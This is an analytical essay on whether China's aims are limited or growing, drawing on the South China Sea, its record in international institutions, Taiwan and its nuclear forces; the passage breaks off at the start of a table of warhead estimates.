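The surge of 1973 is best known for China's seizure of the western Paracels from South Vietnam in January 1974. Chubb thinks the scientific surveys that followed are more revealing. Chinese ships surveyed wide stretches of open water far beyond the islands, collecting data useful for fishing, shipping, drilling and naval operations. In negotiations on the new law of the sea, which had opened in 1973, China joined other developing countries in demanding 200-mile economic zones, and went further than most by claiming control over foreign military activity in them. Demanding the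 zones suited Maoist politics but was bad for China, because they gave its neighbours rights over much of the sea it wanted. The head of China's delegation recalled realising this only in 1976, when a foreign delegate handed him the calculations.

In 1987 China moved into the Spratlys, where it had held nothing. Its planners judged correctly that neither superpower would intervene as long as the victim appeared to be Vietnam. Chinese and Vietnamese forces fought a naval battle there in March 1988, which remains China's last military clash in the South China Sea. The third surge followed the Soviet collapse and an American military withdrawal from parts of the region. China wrote its claim to the islands into domestic law in 1992 and occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims, in late 1994. The Chinese embassy in Manila blamed junior officials acting without permission, but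 a fisheries official who helped run the operation later recalled secret orders from the ministry or higher.

Opportunity contributed to all three surges, and domestic trouble seems to have restrained China. The advances stopped in 1976, the year Mao died, and again after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. This counts against the popular idea that the Party starts quarrels abroad to distract people at home.

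### Why 2007 was different

The fourth surge has lasted much longer than the others, and it brought regular coercion. Chubb counted 13 new or intensified coercive acts in the 37 years before 2007 and 19 in the nine years from 2007 to 2015. Without the coercive acts, the difference between the two periods is no longer statistically significant. China's most assertive year was 2012, with nine changes, but the rate then fell to about five a year, close to the average since 2007. Ketian Zhang's separate data on Chinese coercion are consistent with the earlier starting date.

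The date rules out several popular explanations of how the surge began. The financial crisis came in 2008, and public interest in the South China Sea rose from 2009. Xi Jinping, who was running a province at the start of 2007, took over the Party only in November 2012. The government also wasn't trying to win public approval, because it concealed what it was doing. It didn't disclose one mid-2007 operation against Vietnamese ships until a television documentary more than six years later.

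Chubb traces the change to decisions that began nearly ten years earlier. In 1998 China passed a law on its economic zone that also reserved unspecified "historic rights". In January 1999 it set up a civilian patrol force, China Marine Surveillance, and in October 2000 the State Council gave the force 1.6 billion yuan for 13 large ocean-going ships and other equipment. The first ship arrived in late 2004 and six more in 2005. The force needed time to learn to keep them at sea for up to 40 days. It began regular patrols in the East China Sea in 2006 and extended them to the South China Sea in early 2007. Foreigners may therefore not see the effects of a decision in Beijing until years later.

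This is good evidence that Xi did not start the policy, but weaker evidence that he made no difference. Chubb sees little reason to think another leader would have been much less assertive, since Xi inherited both the goal and the ships. But China's leaders still had to choose whether to use those ships to ram other vessels. China's position had also weakened by 2007, as Vietnam was developing gas and oil fields inside the nine-dash line with foreign companies, and a plan for joint exploration with Vietnam and the Philippines was failing. One internal report recommended more patrols to "maintain the dispute and highlight presence". Some of the change may therefore have been a reaction to recent losses that nobody had planned for in 1998.

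The dataset also gives a new patrol route the same weight as the seizure of a reef, counting each as one change. Because it covers only China, it can show that China has become more assertive over time, but not whether China has been more assertive than Vietnam or Malaysia would have been with the same navy.

### Island-building and the 2016 ruling

The patrols led directly to China's next gain. In April 2012 the Philippine navy tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal. Two Chinese surveillance ships on a regular patrol were close enough to intervene, and China kept control of the shoal after a stand-off lasting weeks.

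In late 2013 China began dredging sand and coral onto its seven Spratly outposts, and it soon had artificial islands much larger than any of the natural ones. Standing beside President Obama in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise them. China has since equipped them with anti-ship missiles, radar, hangars for fighter aircraft and runways long enough for bombers. It has said that American naval patrols made these defences necessary. Chubb is sceptical, because the islands fit a goal China had pursued for decades before those patrols. China was not the first claimant to build in the Spratlys, and Vietnam has greatly enlarged its own outposts since 2021. But Xi's statement has proved unreliable, and it is more useful evidence than the building itself because it bears on how far others can rely on assurances from China's top leader.

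The Philippines took China to arbitration under the Law of the Sea convention in January 2013, but China refused to take part. It argued that the case was about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover, and that in 2006 it had opted out of compulsory arbitration on sea boundaries. The tribunal rejected both arguments for most of the Philippine claims. In July 2016 it ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources inside the nine-dash line beyond those the convention allows. It also found that nothing in the Spratlys qualifies for a 200-mile zone, that Mischief Reef lies within the Philippines' own zone, and that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. It did not decide who owns any of the land.

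China called the ruling null and void, although the Law of the Sea convention makes such rulings binding. Johnston asked in 2003 whether China breaks the rules of the institutions it joins, and in this case it clearly did. Other great powers have done much the same, which makes China's defiance look less exceptional. The United States, for example, rejected a World Court judgment in Nicaragua's favour in 1986 and has never ratified the convention.

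### Clashes with the Philippines

Rodrigo Duterte, who became president of the Philippines shortly before the ruling, set it aside in the hope of better relations and investment, and China let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal. But Chubb's preliminary figures for the years after 2016 show five to seven new kinds of assertive activity a year, two or three of them coercive. Relations worsened after Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded Duterte in 2022 and gave American forces access to more bases. Much of the trouble has been at Second Thomas Shoal, where a few Philippine marines live on the *Sierra Madre*, a warship that Manila ran aground in 1999 to mark its claim. In June 2024 Chinese coast guards armed with knives and axes stopped boats carrying supplies to the ship, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The next month the two governments agreed on temporary terms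 for supply trips, and the shoal became quieter for a time. At Scarborough Shoal in August 2025, a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship as both chased a Philippine vessel.

Incidents in mid-2026 fell at several levels of Chubb's scale. In June the Philippine coast guard was challenging two Chinese research vessels near Scarborough Shoal (Magbanua, 2026, *PCG to continue monitoring Chinese research vessels at Scarborough Shoal*). Surveys of this kind would count as demonstrative. Later that month the two countries' navies faced each other near the shoal. *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) called the encounter rare, since both sides usually send their coast guards instead. It coincided with the end of a Philippine military exercise with the United States, Japan, Australia and New Zealand.

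On 20 July, Dang (2026) reported in *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal* that men on a Chinese speedboat and a Philippine dinghy had come to blows, just before South-East Asian foreign ministers were due to meet in Manila. Three days later, according to the Philippine account in The Straits Times' *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026), a Chinese coast guard ship fired its water cannon at a Philippine fisheries vessel and hit it indirectly. China said two Philippine ships had intruded despite warnings and it had driven them off, according to The Straits Times' *China says it drove away Philippine vessels in fresh South China Sea incident* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes* that the confrontation continued the next day while China held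 military drills near Hainan, the island province on the sea's northern edge.

Water cannon and scuffles had become familiar by then. Warships would matter more if they began to appear routinely, because the United States has a treaty obligation to help defend the Philippines and a fight between navies would be harder to contain.

### An old claim or growing aims

On one reading, China is enforcing an old and limited claim. The line on the map dates from 1947, and China has not moved beyond it. It has fought no battle in the sea since 1988 and has built on no new reef since Mischief Reef, although dozens are empty and its navy is far stronger than those of its neighbours. Fear could also explain much of its behaviour, since a large part of its imported oil crosses these waters and an enemy could try to cut off the supply.

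The rival reading is that China wants more as it becomes stronger. Friedberg, in *Hegemony with Chinese Characteristics*, argues that rising states typically challenge territorial boundaries as they acquire interests further from home. *The Roots of China's Assertiveness in East Asia* (2021) adds that authoritarian states are especially prone to this, citing Germany and Japan as the historical cases. Three of Chubb's four surges followed a favourable change in the balance of power, and the fourth depended on ships that a poorer China could not have bought.

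Chubb's history partly supports both readings. China's aims did grow, from owning islands to policing a whole sea, so it is misleading to call the present claim merely an inheritance from 1947. But they grew in the 1970s, when China was poor and its navy weak, and largely because the law of the sea was changing. The evidence best fits the view that China's aims have stayed large and fairly stable since then, while its growing power has made it more able to act on them.

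This should worry the Philippines almost as much as growing aims would. It also suggests that a sudden gain in strength, from AI or anything else, would lead China to press its existing claims harder, whether or not it made new ones. It does not show that China is greedy in Glaser's sense, since a frightened state might do the same.

China's future conduct could help show which reading is right. If China began to claim waters outside the line, or used its island bases to keep foreign navies out of the sea altogether, the case for growing aims would be much stronger. If it settled with a weaker neighbour for less than its full claim, as it did on many of its land borders, the case for limited aims would be stronger. So far China has agreed only one sea boundary, with Vietnam in the Gulf of Tonkin, which it signed in December 2000, two months after it paid for the patrol ships.

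## China's record in international institutions

A government can ram its neighbours' boats and still pay its United Nations dues and keep most of its treaties. Johnston doubted in 2003 that the world had a single set of norms, and he made that doubt his main argument in *China in a World of Orders* (2019). By then many American scholars and officials believed that China was challenging "the liberal international order", a loose name for the institutions and norms that the United States and its allies built after 1945. Johnston replied that they had never clearly defined the order or what would count as challenging it.

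### One order or several

Johnston identifies at least four ways to define an international order precisely enough to study it. People who called China a challenger relied on three of them, which tended to treat American interests and the content of the order as almost the same. This is historically inaccurate. The United States, for example, has stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning landmines, as has China. The fourth definition treats order as the pattern that emerges as governments, companies, campaign groups and international bodies deal with one another. Nobody designs the whole pattern, and it can differ between areas such as trade and human rights.

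Johnston therefore counted at least eight separate orders, including those for military affairs, trade, information, the environment and political development (how countries should govern themselves). China accepts some, rejects others and tolerates the rest, so he thought it made little sense to ask whether it accepts "the" order.

*Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, by the American political scientists Weiss and Wallace (2021), provides evidence on several of these fields. China's State Council Information Office gave the government's own account in a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). Johnston's three categories apply to this later evidence roughly as follows.

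| Field | China's conduct | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty and the UN Charter | Defends non-intervention and the authority of the Security Council | Accepts |
| Military affairs | Sends many peacekeepers and helped with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, but rejects the landmine ban | Mostly accepts |
| Trade | Works within the World Trade Organization, but subsidises its firms and restricts foreign ones | Lives with |
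| Environment | Resisted limits on its emissions in 2009, then backed the Paris Agreement in 2015 | Lives with |
| Information | Wants each state to control the internet inside its borders | Mostly rejects |
| Political development | Opposes placing individual political rights above the authority of the state | Rejects |

China's support is clearest on sovereignty. At first it opposed the "responsibility to protect", the principle that outsiders may intervene to stop genocide and similar crimes. It later signed a narrower version and endorsed its use in several places, including Sudan's Darfur region, Libya and Mali. It became warier after the 2011 intervention in Libya ended with the killing of Muammar al-Qaddafi, and vetoed some resolutions on Syria that it thought might lead to forcible regime change. But it kept defending the Security Council's right to decide whether to intervene.

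The State Council Information Office also cites China's share of the UN's regular budget, which rose from less than 1 percent in 2000 to more than 20 percent in 2025. This is limited evidence that China supports the UN, because the UN sets each member's share by a formula based mainly on national income. Peacekeeping is better evidence because it is voluntary. China has sent more than 50,000 peacekeepers to 29 operations and now contributes more troops than any other permanent member of the Security Council. Still, China has its own reasons to support the UN Charter, which gives it a veto and protects the Party from outside interference.

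Johnston's approach guards well against sweeping labels, but it offers no obvious way to combine its findings across fields into an overall judgement. *China and the challenge to global order*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, also finds that China's conduct varies, but stresses that only a handful of treaties matter greatly, such as those on sovereign equality and freedom of navigation. It concludes that China now seeks to subvert long-standing arrangements in several fields. If China kept every environmental treaty but closed the South China Sea to foreign navies, it would do well on most of Johnston's list despite having transformed Asia.

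China's record in international institutions is also weak evidence of its military ambitions. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, distinguish wanting to change the international order from wanting to change the balance of military power. A state may want one without the other. China could sincerely support the UN and also want to be the strongest military power in Asia.

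### Which rules the Party resists

Weiss and Wallace trace the variation in China's behaviour to two features of its domestic politics. The first is centrality, or how closely a government thinks an issue bears on its survival. Since Mao's death the Party has justified its rule by nationalism, economic growth and public safety. When an international issue affects one of these, Chinese leaders will invest heavily in it and find it hard to give way to foreigners. The second feature is heterogeneity, or how much people and interest groups inside China disagree. When they disagree a lot, negotiations will be slow and compliance patchy, because the government has to buy off the losers or let them cheat.

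Taiwan is central to the Party's survival and causes little disagreement in China, so Beijing is rigid about it, even pressing airlines and hotel chains not to list the island as a country. Peacekeeping is neither central nor controversial, and China moved from opposing it in the 1970s to taking an active part. Control of the internet is central but divisive. China promotes "cyber sovereignty" abroad but has tolerated many of the private networks that people at home use to get round its censorship. Stopping the spread of missile technology matters less to the Party's survival, but some Chinese exporters have a strong interest in selling the technology. China helped redesign an Iranian reactor to produce less plutonium, but it failed to stop exports of missile technology to Iran.

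Climate policy is the most useful case, because China changed direction while the Party stayed in power. At Copenhagen in 2009, its negotiators put growth first. The American embassy in Beijing had been measuring fine particles in the air since 2008 and publishing the results hourly, over official objections. In the autumn of 2011, its readings went off the scale while the city government reported slight pollution. A property developer with more than 16 million social media followers asked whether the government should monitor these particles, and over 90 percent of the 40,000 people who replied said yes. Days later the premier promised better monitoring, and new standards followed in February 2012.

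Coal causes much of China's smog and also emits carbon dioxide, so measures against smog also helped limit carbon emissions. In November 2014 Xi agreed with Obama that China's emissions would stop growing by 2030, and Chinese support was then essential to the Paris Agreement. When a trade war and tighter credit threatened growth in 2018, the government loosened its rules on industrial pollution and the smog returned to Beijing. Weiss and Wallace conclude that China's climate leadership was mostly a by-product of its domestic needs.

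Their account also explains why a broken promise may be weak evidence of Beijing's intentions. In 2018 investigators traced a rise in a banned ozone-destroying gas to chemical plants in China, which were using it because the substitute cost more and worked less well. Other governments could not easily tell whether Beijing had negotiated in bad faith or had failed to control its own firms. Anyone who negotiates AI limits with China will face the same problem if Chinese companies can profit by evading them.

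The theory's main weakness is that an issue's centrality is easier to see afterwards than beforehand. Lobbyists try to make their own interests look vital to the nation. When China was negotiating to join the World Trade Organization, telecoms officials warned that foreign internet companies would steal economic information and help dissidents, and they won their industry more protection than many others received. Judging an issue's importance by how hard Beijing fights over it makes the argument circular. The climate case mostly avoids this problem because the public anger came before the change in policy.

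If Weiss and Wallace are right, the Party would be content with a more conservative version of the present order, in which governments leave one another's internal affairs alone. This makes Chinese revisionism look defensive, but a regime's defensive aims can extend far beyond its borders. The national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in June 2020 covers offences by anyone, anywhere in the world. Britain said the law broke China's commitments under the two countries' 1984 agreement on Hong Kong. A Party that regards foreign critics as a threat to its survival may never feel safe. That makes it hard to apply Glaser's test of whether a state would still expand if it were secure.

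### The Human Rights Council

One question Johnston asked in 2003 was whether a state changes an institution's rules in ways that defeat the institution's purpose. China came closest to doing so on human rights, and that is still the case. The UN Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission on Human Rights in 2006, has 47 elected member states and examines, among other things, how governments treat their own people. China has served six terms on the council, which its State Council Information Office cites as proof of the country's standing.

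According to *How China Sees World Order*, a 2016 article in the American magazine The National Interest, China firmly rejects most of the human rights order. In 2017 its diplomats nevertheless won a vote in the UN Human Rights Council, by 30 to 13 with three abstentions, for a resolution on the contribution of development to human rights. They have since promoted other resolutions there on inequality and the legacies of colonialism.

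Critics worry that the emphasis on development pushes other concerns aside. A government that puts development first can answer a question about imprisoned lawyers with figures on poverty. Criticising a government by name can also start to look like an offence if cooperation between governments is treated as the proper method. Weiss and Wallace also find that China has tried to shift human rights obligations towards state sovereignty, government oversight of civil society and economic growth.

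In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted against debating a report by the UN's own human rights office. The report, published five weeks earlier, had said that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Western governments had asked only for a debate, and they lost by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Several Muslim-majority countries voted with China, which broke no rules in opposing the debate.

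Some of the ideas China promotes originated elsewhere. The General Assembly declared a right to development in 1986, with only the United States voting against. Many governments that side with China have their own reasons to dislike outside scrutiny. China's aims on human rights may not have grown much, since it was already using procedural motions in the 1990s to block votes on its record.

On human rights, the critics are largely right that China works inside an institution to weaken its purpose. But generalising from this is risky. Weiss and Wallace observe that the Party has spent little energy fighting liberal principles abroad except where they threaten its rule, and human rights scrutiny threatens it directly. China may behave quite differently in an institution that helps it grow.

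### Trade and development banks

China has 24 free trade agreements with 31 countries and regions, according to its State Council Information Office. It has also said that it will not seek new "special and differential treatment", the easier terms available to developing countries, in current or future negotiations at the World Trade Organization. The concession is real but limited, because China keeps the terms it already has. It also does not address China's subsidies or its barriers to foreign companies, which foreign governments complain about more.

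China has built its own development finance institutions. In 2015 it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain, Germany and France were among the 57 founding members, although Washington had urged its allies not to join. Weiss and Wallace note that the bank responded to international pressure by adopting language on environmental and social harm similar to that of developed countries. China also set up the New Development Bank with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. By March 2026 that bank had approved $42.9 billion in loans for 139 projects, less than the World Bank commits in a year.

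A 2026 report from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs argues that both banks help China export its model of development through heavy investment. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the banks a threat to the existing lenders. Borrowers now have more choice, and China has more influence over how poorer countries grow.

### When the United States leaves

Steve Chan criticised the assumption that established powers do not want change, and it was already doubtful in Trump's first term. The World Trade Organization's appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and the Biden administration continued to do so. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement. A year later he ordered its withdrawal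 from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN's main climate convention.

When the United States leaves an international institution, China's conduct there becomes much harder to interpret. Suppose one Chinese government sincerely values the World Health Organization and another cares only about weakening the United States. While the United States is the organisation's main defender, the two may act differently. Once the United States leaves, both will praise the organisation, offer it help and blame the Americans for abandoning it. Chinese support for the old rules is therefore weaker evidence in 2026 than it was in 2003 that China is content with the existing order.

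The June 2026 white paper uses this opportunity to accuse "a certain major power" of quitting international organisations, cutting off their funding, blocking Security Council resolutions and paralysing the trade court. Much of this is accurate, and it is also useful propaganda.

In *The Defensive Aggressor* (2026), Zenobia Chan, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that Beijing is presenting itself as a predictable status quo power in order to divide the United States from its allies in Europe and South-East Asia. She thinks China's basic goals of keeping the regime stable, the economy growing and the country's territory intact have changed little since 1949, and she does not infer grand ambitions from its diplomacy. But China's pursuit of safety frightens others. After American pressure forced a Hong Kong company out of ports at the Panama Canal, for example, Beijing summoned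 executives from the two shipping lines that had temporarily taken over. Outsiders saw this as coercion, although China saw itself as protecting its trade routes.

Da Wei, who directs a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told a seminar that China had neither the will nor the capacity to take America's place (Yang, 2026, *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?*). He thought the United States was choosing to give up its leadership of institutions, while keeping its national power and relying more on coercion and deals. A Chinese expert speaking in public has reason to sound modest about his country's aims, but his point about capacity is plausible.

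China's behavior is more informative when it cannot both defend the rules and oppose Washington, as with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The UN Charter forbids such attacks, but condemning Russia would have hurt China's most important partner and pleased the United States. When 141 countries deplored the invasion in the General Assembly in March 2022, China abstained. It still says that every state's territorial integrity deserves respect, and adds that everyone's "legitimate security concerns" do too.

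Beijing has long condemned American "long-arm jurisdiction", the practice of applying national law to companies abroad. Yet in October 2025 China announced export controls on foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended them the next month as part of a truce with Washington. The controls may have been only a bargaining move, but they relied on the same practice that Beijing condemns.

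The trade pledge is evidence for the other side. Washington had demanded for years that China stop claiming the privileges of a developing country, so the pledge gave a rival something it wanted. Together, these cases suggest that China values many of the rules but will set them aside to protect a partner or gain leverage. Its rejection of the 2016 South China Sea ruling fits this description, as does much American conduct.

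### The Global Governance Initiative

Xi put forward China's main proposal of this period, the Global Governance Initiative, in September 2025. It followed three earlier initiatives on development, security and relations between civilisations. In its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists three faults in the present system: developing countries have too little say, the UN has lost authority, and international bodies achieve too little. The five principles it proposes in response are sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, putting people first and getting real results. The ministry denies that China wants to overturn the existing order or build another framework outside it.

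The State Council Information Office says that nearly 160 countries and international organisations support the initiative, and that more than 60 countries have joined a "group of friends". But a government gives up almost nothing by endorsing sovereign equality. *A New World Disorder?* (Leonard, 2026) quotes the Peking University scholar Wang Jisi, who said of the three earlier initiatives that China chooses principles it expects no country to oppose, and contrasted this with something specific, like condemning Russia. The number of supporters may therefore mainly reflect how vague the proposal is.

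Western analysts have mostly accepted China's claim that it wants to keep the UN. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (Chatham House, 2026) concludes that Beijing wants to rebalance the system, not dismantle it. The white paper offers no major new funding, whereas the United States paid heavily for its leadership after 1945. The commentary suggests that China hopes to gain influence more cheaply, by changing how other countries think about sovereignty, development and security. An earlier Chatham House study (2025) noted that Chinese writing on the first three initiatives was clearly directed against the United States.

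China's message is aimed mainly at poorer countries. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) in Washington considers it powerful because many of these countries have long resented their small voice in international bodies. ICAS adds that they are not a single bloc, and that many want more independence from every major power, including China. China's proposals for reform also leave its own advantages intact. It favours more developing countries on the Security Council but hasn't offered to give up its veto.

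Writing from India, Banerjee (2025) sees a bid for leadership in *China's Ambition to Reform Global Governance*. She points to outer space, cyberspace and disruptive technologies, where China wants to take part while governments are still writing the rules. China's foreign ministry likewise names AI as a field with gaps to fill. The labels "status quo" and "revisionist" are of little use in such fields because there is hardly any status quo to defend or revise.

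Leonard, who directs the European Council on Foreign Relations, reads Chinese aims differently, based on work from 2024 that predates the initiative. The Chinese thinkers he studied expected decades of disorder and cared more about how China would survive it than about designing a new order. They wanted neither to preserve the status quo nor to replace the United States as the world's policeman. This usefully corrects the idea that Beijing has a plan for running the world. But Leonard also shows that Chinese scholars follow their leaders closely, so their views are not very independent evidence of official aims. Very few articles used the phrase "great changes unseen in a century" before 2017, when a senior official adopted it. About 3,700 used it in 2018, the year Xi endorsed it.

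The institutions that China creates are better evidence than its principles. In October 2025, the International Organization for Mediation, which China initiated, opened in Hong Kong with 33 founding signatories. The State Council Information Office presents it as a complement to existing courts. Mediation works only if both sides accept the outcome, so China cannot lose a case there as it did in 2016. This fits Weiss and Wallace's expectation that Beijing's major new projects will seldom limit its own freedom of action. If China proposed a body that could rule against it and then obeyed an unwelcome decision, that would be far more convincing than further endorsements.

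## Taiwan and the growth of China's nuclear forces

Diplomatic pledges are easy to make, so people who call China revisionist tend to base their argument on its armed forces, above all the pressure on Taiwan and the growth of the nuclear arsenal. The two have been linked since the 1950s. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) traces China's 1955 decision to build the bomb to the nuclear threats it felt it had faced in the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises.

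### Two versions of the status quo

China ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895, and the Republic of China took over the island in 1945. Four years later the Communists won the civil war on the mainland, and the defeated government moved to Taipei. The People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan. The island now has about 23 million people and its own army and currency, and it has elected its president directly since 1996. Few governments recognise it as a state. Japan gave up the island in the 1951 peace treaty, which did not specify who would receive it, and the United States still takes no position on sovereignty over Taiwan.

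When Washington switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979, it acknowledged the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China but did not endorse it. That year Congress passed a law providing for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan. American policy has since left open whether the United States would fight for the island. A 2005 Chinese law authorises force if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out, which leaves Beijing to decide when that has happened.

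Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, describe Beijing's complaint about American policy on Taiwan. Chinese leaders believe that they would have taken the island early in the Cold War if the United States had not intervened, and that Washington later broke repeated commitments to walk away from Taipei. They now accuse the United States of tacitly backing independence, upgrading its quasi-official ties with Taiwan and reviving a military alliance in all but name. In December 2025 Trump announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, the largest ever, and American training of Taiwanese forces appears to be expanding. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, calls China's efforts to change the status quo in the strait the greatest risk of war between China and the United States.

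Each accusation is partly true, because the two governments mean different things by the status quo. Beijing means the understanding of the 1970s, in which Taiwan had no official American ties and would one day join China. Washington means the present situation, in which Taiwan governs itself and is at peace. Public opinion in Taiwan has moved away from Beijing's version. When National Chengchi University in Taipei began polling on identity in 1992, fewer than one in five people called themselves only Taiwanese, and more than three in five do now. If Taiwan carries on as it is, unification becomes less likely, so Beijing can see a lack of change as a loss. But only China threatens to use force to get the version it wants, and by Schweller's definition that threat makes its policy on Taiwan evidence of revisionism.

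### From missile tests to silent drills

In June 1995 the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell, his old university. China responded with months of exercises and missile tests. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, it fired missiles into the sea near the island's two main ports. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and Lee won easily. Johnston reported in *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* that many analysts inside China thought the affair's only benefit was to make future threats of force more credible.

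The pressure eased between 2008 and 2016, when Taiwan's president favoured closer ties with the mainland. It grew again after the Democratic Progressive Party, which rejects Beijing's claim, returned to power. Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves inside an air defence identification zone that stretches well beyond its airspace. Its defence ministry counted about 380 Chinese military flights into the zone in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024.

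After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, China held exercises around the island and fired ballistic missiles, some of which flew over it, according to Japan. Its aircraft also began to ignore the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait that both sides had mostly respected. Crossings had been rare since the 1990s, according to The Daily Signal's *Countdown to 2027*, and are now routine.

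Large named exercises have since become common. CSIS's *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* lists two for that year, Strait Thunder-2025A and Justice Mission 2025. The Pentagon concluded that in 2024 China had tested essential components of its options for invading Taiwan. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the tests included drills to strike American forces in the Pacific and block access to key ports. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told the army to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

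The latest figures are lower. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell 2026) gives Taiwan's official monthly counts of Chinese military flights around the island, which cover a wider area than the identification zone. The counts total 2,558 for January to November 2026, or about 233 a month. November was the busiest month, with 294 flights, 137 of which crossed the median line, but the ministry had counted 402 in November 2025 and 420 in November 2024. Chinese coast guard ships had made 72 incursions by the end of November. Two of the November incursions were law-enforcement patrols in the economic zone east of Taiwan. On Chubb's scale, these patrols are demonstrative acts, one step below coercion.

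China also carried out an unusual naval deployment in early November, described in the Reuters report *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026). A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had at one point massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels across the western Pacific, a larger naval deployment than for Justice Mission 2025. The drills included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities. China announced no exercise and called its aircraft carrier's voyage routine. In a major speech that week, Xi urged peaceful unification and did not mention force.

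An unnamed official in Taipei compared China to a robber who keeps his gun in his coat pocket, so that he frightens the bank teller but nobody sounds the alarm. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks the activity of October and November was more likely several overlapping operations than a single coordinated exercise. The official has reason to make the threat sound deliberate, but more than 100 ships would be alarming whatever the plan behind them.

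The drop in flights doesn't show that China has become more patient. Xi was due to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen in mid-November, and Taiwan detected an average of only four Chinese aircraft a day in the week around the meetings. It detected none on 28 November, when the island held local elections, and China may have held back because of what it learned in 1996. Corruption investigations have also removed dozens of senior Chinese officers, which the Pentagon expects to cause some disruption. China's aim has changed much less over thirty years than its means of pursuing it. It could do little about two American carrier groups in 1996, but it now has missiles, submarines and satellites designed to keep such groups away.

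### After Taiwan

In *The Strategy of Denial* (2021), Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, made the best-known case that China would not stop at Taiwan. His premise is that China wants to dominate Asia. A coalition of the United States and China's neighbours would be strong enough to prevent this, so China's best plan is to avoid fighting them all at once. It would attack one exposed member at a time, in wars short and limited enough that the others would rather accept the result than fight to reverse it.

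In Colby's view, Taiwan is the obvious place for China to begin because it is close to China, diplomatically isolated and partly dependent on American help. He argues that if the United States failed to defend it, other Asian governments would doubt American promises to protect them from China, and some would make terms with Beijing. Colby told the Senate in March 2025 that Taiwan was very important to the United States but not an existential interest, and that the core American interest was to deny China regional hegemony. His case for defending the island therefore depends heavily on what would happen in the rest of Asia if it fell.

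Geography lends the argument some support. Taiwan sits in the middle of the first island chain, which runs from Japan to the Philippines and beyond and hems in China's navy. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) says the chain is the current focus of China's military. Brendan Green and Caitlin Talmadge argued in a 2022 article, *Then What?*, that submarine bases and underwater listening devices on Taiwan's east coast would help China track and attack American ships in the Philippine Sea. China would gain this advantage even if it had taken the island purely out of national pride.

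Scobell and He take the opposite view. They think Beijing's main goals are to keep the country whole and the Party in power, and that its ambitions abroad mostly extend those goals. They accept that China threatens American interests, but they see no detailed plan for world domination. They also criticise analysts who measure China's growing capabilities and then assume the largest ambitions those capabilities could serve. This is a good objection to Colby, who does much more to explain how a China seeking hegemony should behave than to show that China seeks it.

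China's claim to Taiwan predates Communist rule, as the Republic of China was already demanding the island's return during the Second World War. But the claim's limits are less clear than the phrase "bounded aim" suggests. Beijing regards the Senkaku Islands, which the United States has agreed to help Japan defend, as part of Taiwan. The government in Taipei also holds the largest natural island in the Spratlys. If China took everything it considers part of Taiwan, it would still have disputes with Japan and several South-East Asian states.

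If Colby is right, China would use Taiwan as a base and turn to another exposed neighbour, quite possibly the Philippines. It would keep building landing ships and overseas bases, and would press Japan and South Korea to send American forces home. If China's aim is limited, it would be busy governing a hostile population and repairing its trade. It would have less reason to enlarge its landing forces and would try to convince its neighbours that it would go no further, though it would keep pressing its existing claims at sea.

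For the first few years these two futures might look much alike. Any Chinese government would put missiles and aircraft on Taiwan to defend it against a counter-attack, and frightened neighbours would rearm, which China might treat as a new threat. The clearest difference would be whether China attacked land it had never claimed or demanded that its neighbours end their American alliances. That evidence would arrive too late to help Washington decide whether to defend Taiwan. China's record so far fits Schweller's jackal, which wants more but avoids great risks, better than his wolf. The record is strong evidence that China would use force over Taiwan, but much weaker evidence that a series of conquests would follow.

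### How many warheads

China publishes no figure for its nuclear arsenal, so every number is an estimate. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) gives the Pentagon's figures as 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024. Largely the same people make the two non-governmental estimates, one for SIPRI in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) and one for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

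| Estimate | 2020 | Latest | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
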